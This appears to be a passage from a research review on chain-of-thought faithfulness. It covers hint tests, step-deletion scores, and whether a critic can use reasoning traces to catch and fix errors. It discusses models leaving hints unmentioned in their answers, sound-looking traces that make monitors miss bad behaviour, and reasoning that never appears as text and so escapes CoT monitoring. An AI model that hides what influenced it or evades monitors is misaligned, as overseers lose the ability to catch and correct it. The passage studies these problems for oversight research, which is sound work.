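A critic that read only the answers would find the hint in about a third of the cases, compared with about 88% if it also read the traces. Hidden traces would therefore give a critic much information that the answers lack, at least about this kind of influence.

Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its trace but not in its answer in 19.6% of cases, compared with 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned a hint in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers.

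The models were not necessarily concealing the hint, because the prompt told them to select exactly one answer and a one-letter reply has no room for an explanation. The rules also counted ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" as references to some of the hints. A long trace is more likely than a short answer to contain such a word by accident, so the 55.4% may be too high. Paraphrases that the rules missed could make the figure too high or too low.

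### Removing a step

The second kind of test changes the reasoning instead of the question. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had 16 models solve problems step by step. They then deleted one sentence of the solution, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer again.

Necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences that lead the model back to its original answer when it sees only that sentence and the question. The researchers combine them into one score:

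score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

A score near 1 means that almost every step matters and no single step is enough. The table gives results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and for GSM8K math problems.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Math: necessity | Math: sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
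| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

For most of the general-purpose models, deleting a step rarely changed the answer. Basu and Chakraborty call such steps decorative when writing them out doesn't improve accuracy either. For closed models, the deleted sentences came from the written solution, so these results aren't direct evidence about the hidden trace.

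Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary made little difference to necessity on the film reviews, which was 15.4%, compared with 14.1% for the ordinary prompt. The type of problem mattered more. For Claude Opus, necessity was 3% on invented reviews with a single clue, such as one strongly negative word, and 35% on those with conflicting clues, such as praise for the story and criticism of the acting.

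### Why an unnecessary step may still matter

A model can use a step to reach an answer even if it could reach the same answer without that step. Suppose the question is where the director of *The Ninth Ferry* was born, and the solution says that Ilse Varga directed the film and that Varga was born in Szeged. If a researcher deletes the first sentence, the second still contains the answer. If the model could also work out the answer again from the question, this test would count both sentences as unnecessary.

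Basu and Chakraborty consider the possibility that a model has several independent routes to the answer. They argue that with k routes, at most 1/k of the steps can be necessary, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% on film reviews would imply at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But the inequality points the other way:

necessity ≤ 1/k, so k ≤ 1/necessity

The result implies at most 1,000 routes. Just two routes would reduce necessity to zero, because deleting a step from one leaves the other intact.

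Steps can also help as a group when no single one is necessary. Writing out the solution raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on the math problems by 55 percentage points, although deleting any one sentence seldom changed its answer. A model that can answer correctly without the trace will also look unfaithful in any test of this kind. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* describes a similar problem with an earlier measure of how much answers depend on traces.

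The high scores are harder to trust than the low ones. A film review has only two possible labels, so random guessing would match the model's original answer about half the time. When o4-mini was given the review and one step, it repeated its original answer 1.6% of the time. It probably often gave no answer that the program could read, perhaps because the prompt restricted it to judging from that step alone. It seems unlikely that it switched to the other label in nearly every case.

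Errors in extracting answers can greatly distort necessity scores. On a news classification task, a fault in the answer-extraction program initially gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73%, which fell to 3.5% after the researchers fixed the fault. They attribute the high scores of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, but the unreadable answers should be checked first.

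### What a critic needs from a trace

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of the model's behavior, and estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique did so. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that hint tests are too strict, because a trace can leave out a hint without misrepresenting the rest of the reasoning.

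In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad that helps the model remember and plan, rather than as a full report of what happened inside the model. In METR's experiments, traces were almost always faithful when the problem was complex enough that the model had to write out its reasoning.

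One commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a post about Anthropic's study, argues that hint tests reveal little about problems with long chains of dependent steps, because following a hint takes very little reasoning. Step-by-step correction would be most useful on those problems. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes that difficulty alone makes a trace reliable. It also distinguishes why a model gave an answer from which steps it took. Hint tests address the first question, while error localization depends mostly on the second.

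A correction succeeds if changing a step in the trace fixes the answer. Suppose the trace for *The Ninth Ferry* names Tomas Breen as the director of the 1958 film. The critic can check that claim, replace Breen with Varga and let the generator continue. If the new answer is the correct one, "Szeged", the change has worked, even if the model had computed its original answer, "Trieste", before it wrote the sentence about Breen.

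Earlier experiments suggest that correcting reasoning steps will improve answers for some models and tasks but not others. A wrong number in the first step greatly reduced a small DeepSeek model's accuracy, but better rules in REFINER's logic task hardly improved GPT-3.5's conclusions.

A repair through the trace needs three things to go right:

P(repair) = P(the error appears in the trace) × P(the critic finds it) × P(the answer follows the corrected step)

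Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose they are 90%, 45% and 70%, where the second is close to what SearchAuditor achieved on long searches. The repair then succeeds 28% of the time. A trace that always contained the error would raise this only to 32%, but a critic that found 90% of the errors would raise it to 57%. With these numbers, the critic's skill limits repair much more than the faithfulness of the trace does.

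For a search agent, faithfulness is only in question for the reasoning between searches, because what the model writes later doesn't change the log of queries and documents.

### When a trace misleads the critic

A convincing trace could make a critic worse at judging the answer. The Science News article *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes recent research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. That research concerns bad behavior, not ordinary mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence about correction. In the experiment by Yeadon and colleagues, the wrong reference answers misled verifiers in a similar way.

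Whether the trace helps overall depends on how often the error appears in it. Suppose a critic flags 50% of wrong answers without seeing the trace. With the trace, it flags 80% of wrong answers when the trace shows the error, but only 20% when the trace looks sound.

| Wrong answers with a visible error in the trace | Flagged with the trace | Flagged without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 68% | 50% |
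| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |

The figures are invented, but an experiment could measure the real ones by having the same critic judge the same wrong answers with and without their traces. Until then, a cautious developer could run the critic both ways and look more closely at any answer that gets different verdicts. Checking individual claims against documents should also help, because a well-written argument doesn't change what is in the documents.

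### Reasoning that never becomes text

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra could do this for math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only those that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better text prediction in the first stage of training and to some changes in model design. The ability is therefore likely to keep growing as models improve.

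Some researchers build models to reason without text. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call this implicit reasoning. A sequence of internal states h₁, …, h_L replaces the written steps, and the model outputs only the answer. This saves time and computing power because the model doesn't have to turn each step into words.

A critic that reads text still has this problem when a model's weights are open. A developer can record the model's internal states, but these are lists of numbers, and finding a factual mistake in them requires a different kind of tool. CRITIC-R1 would have no written reasoning to read, and AlignRAG could compare only the final response with the documents.

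Training may counteract part of the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model for writing traces that carry information about its output. The stage requires no labels, and it made the traces more relevant to the final answers. The developer of an open model could add this stage, but customers of a closed model would depend on the provider to add it.

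The search log may also be empty, because a model may answer from memory instead of looking up the film. If an open model answers "Trieste" from memory without writing anything first, its developer has no written step to correct, even with the ability to inspect every weight.
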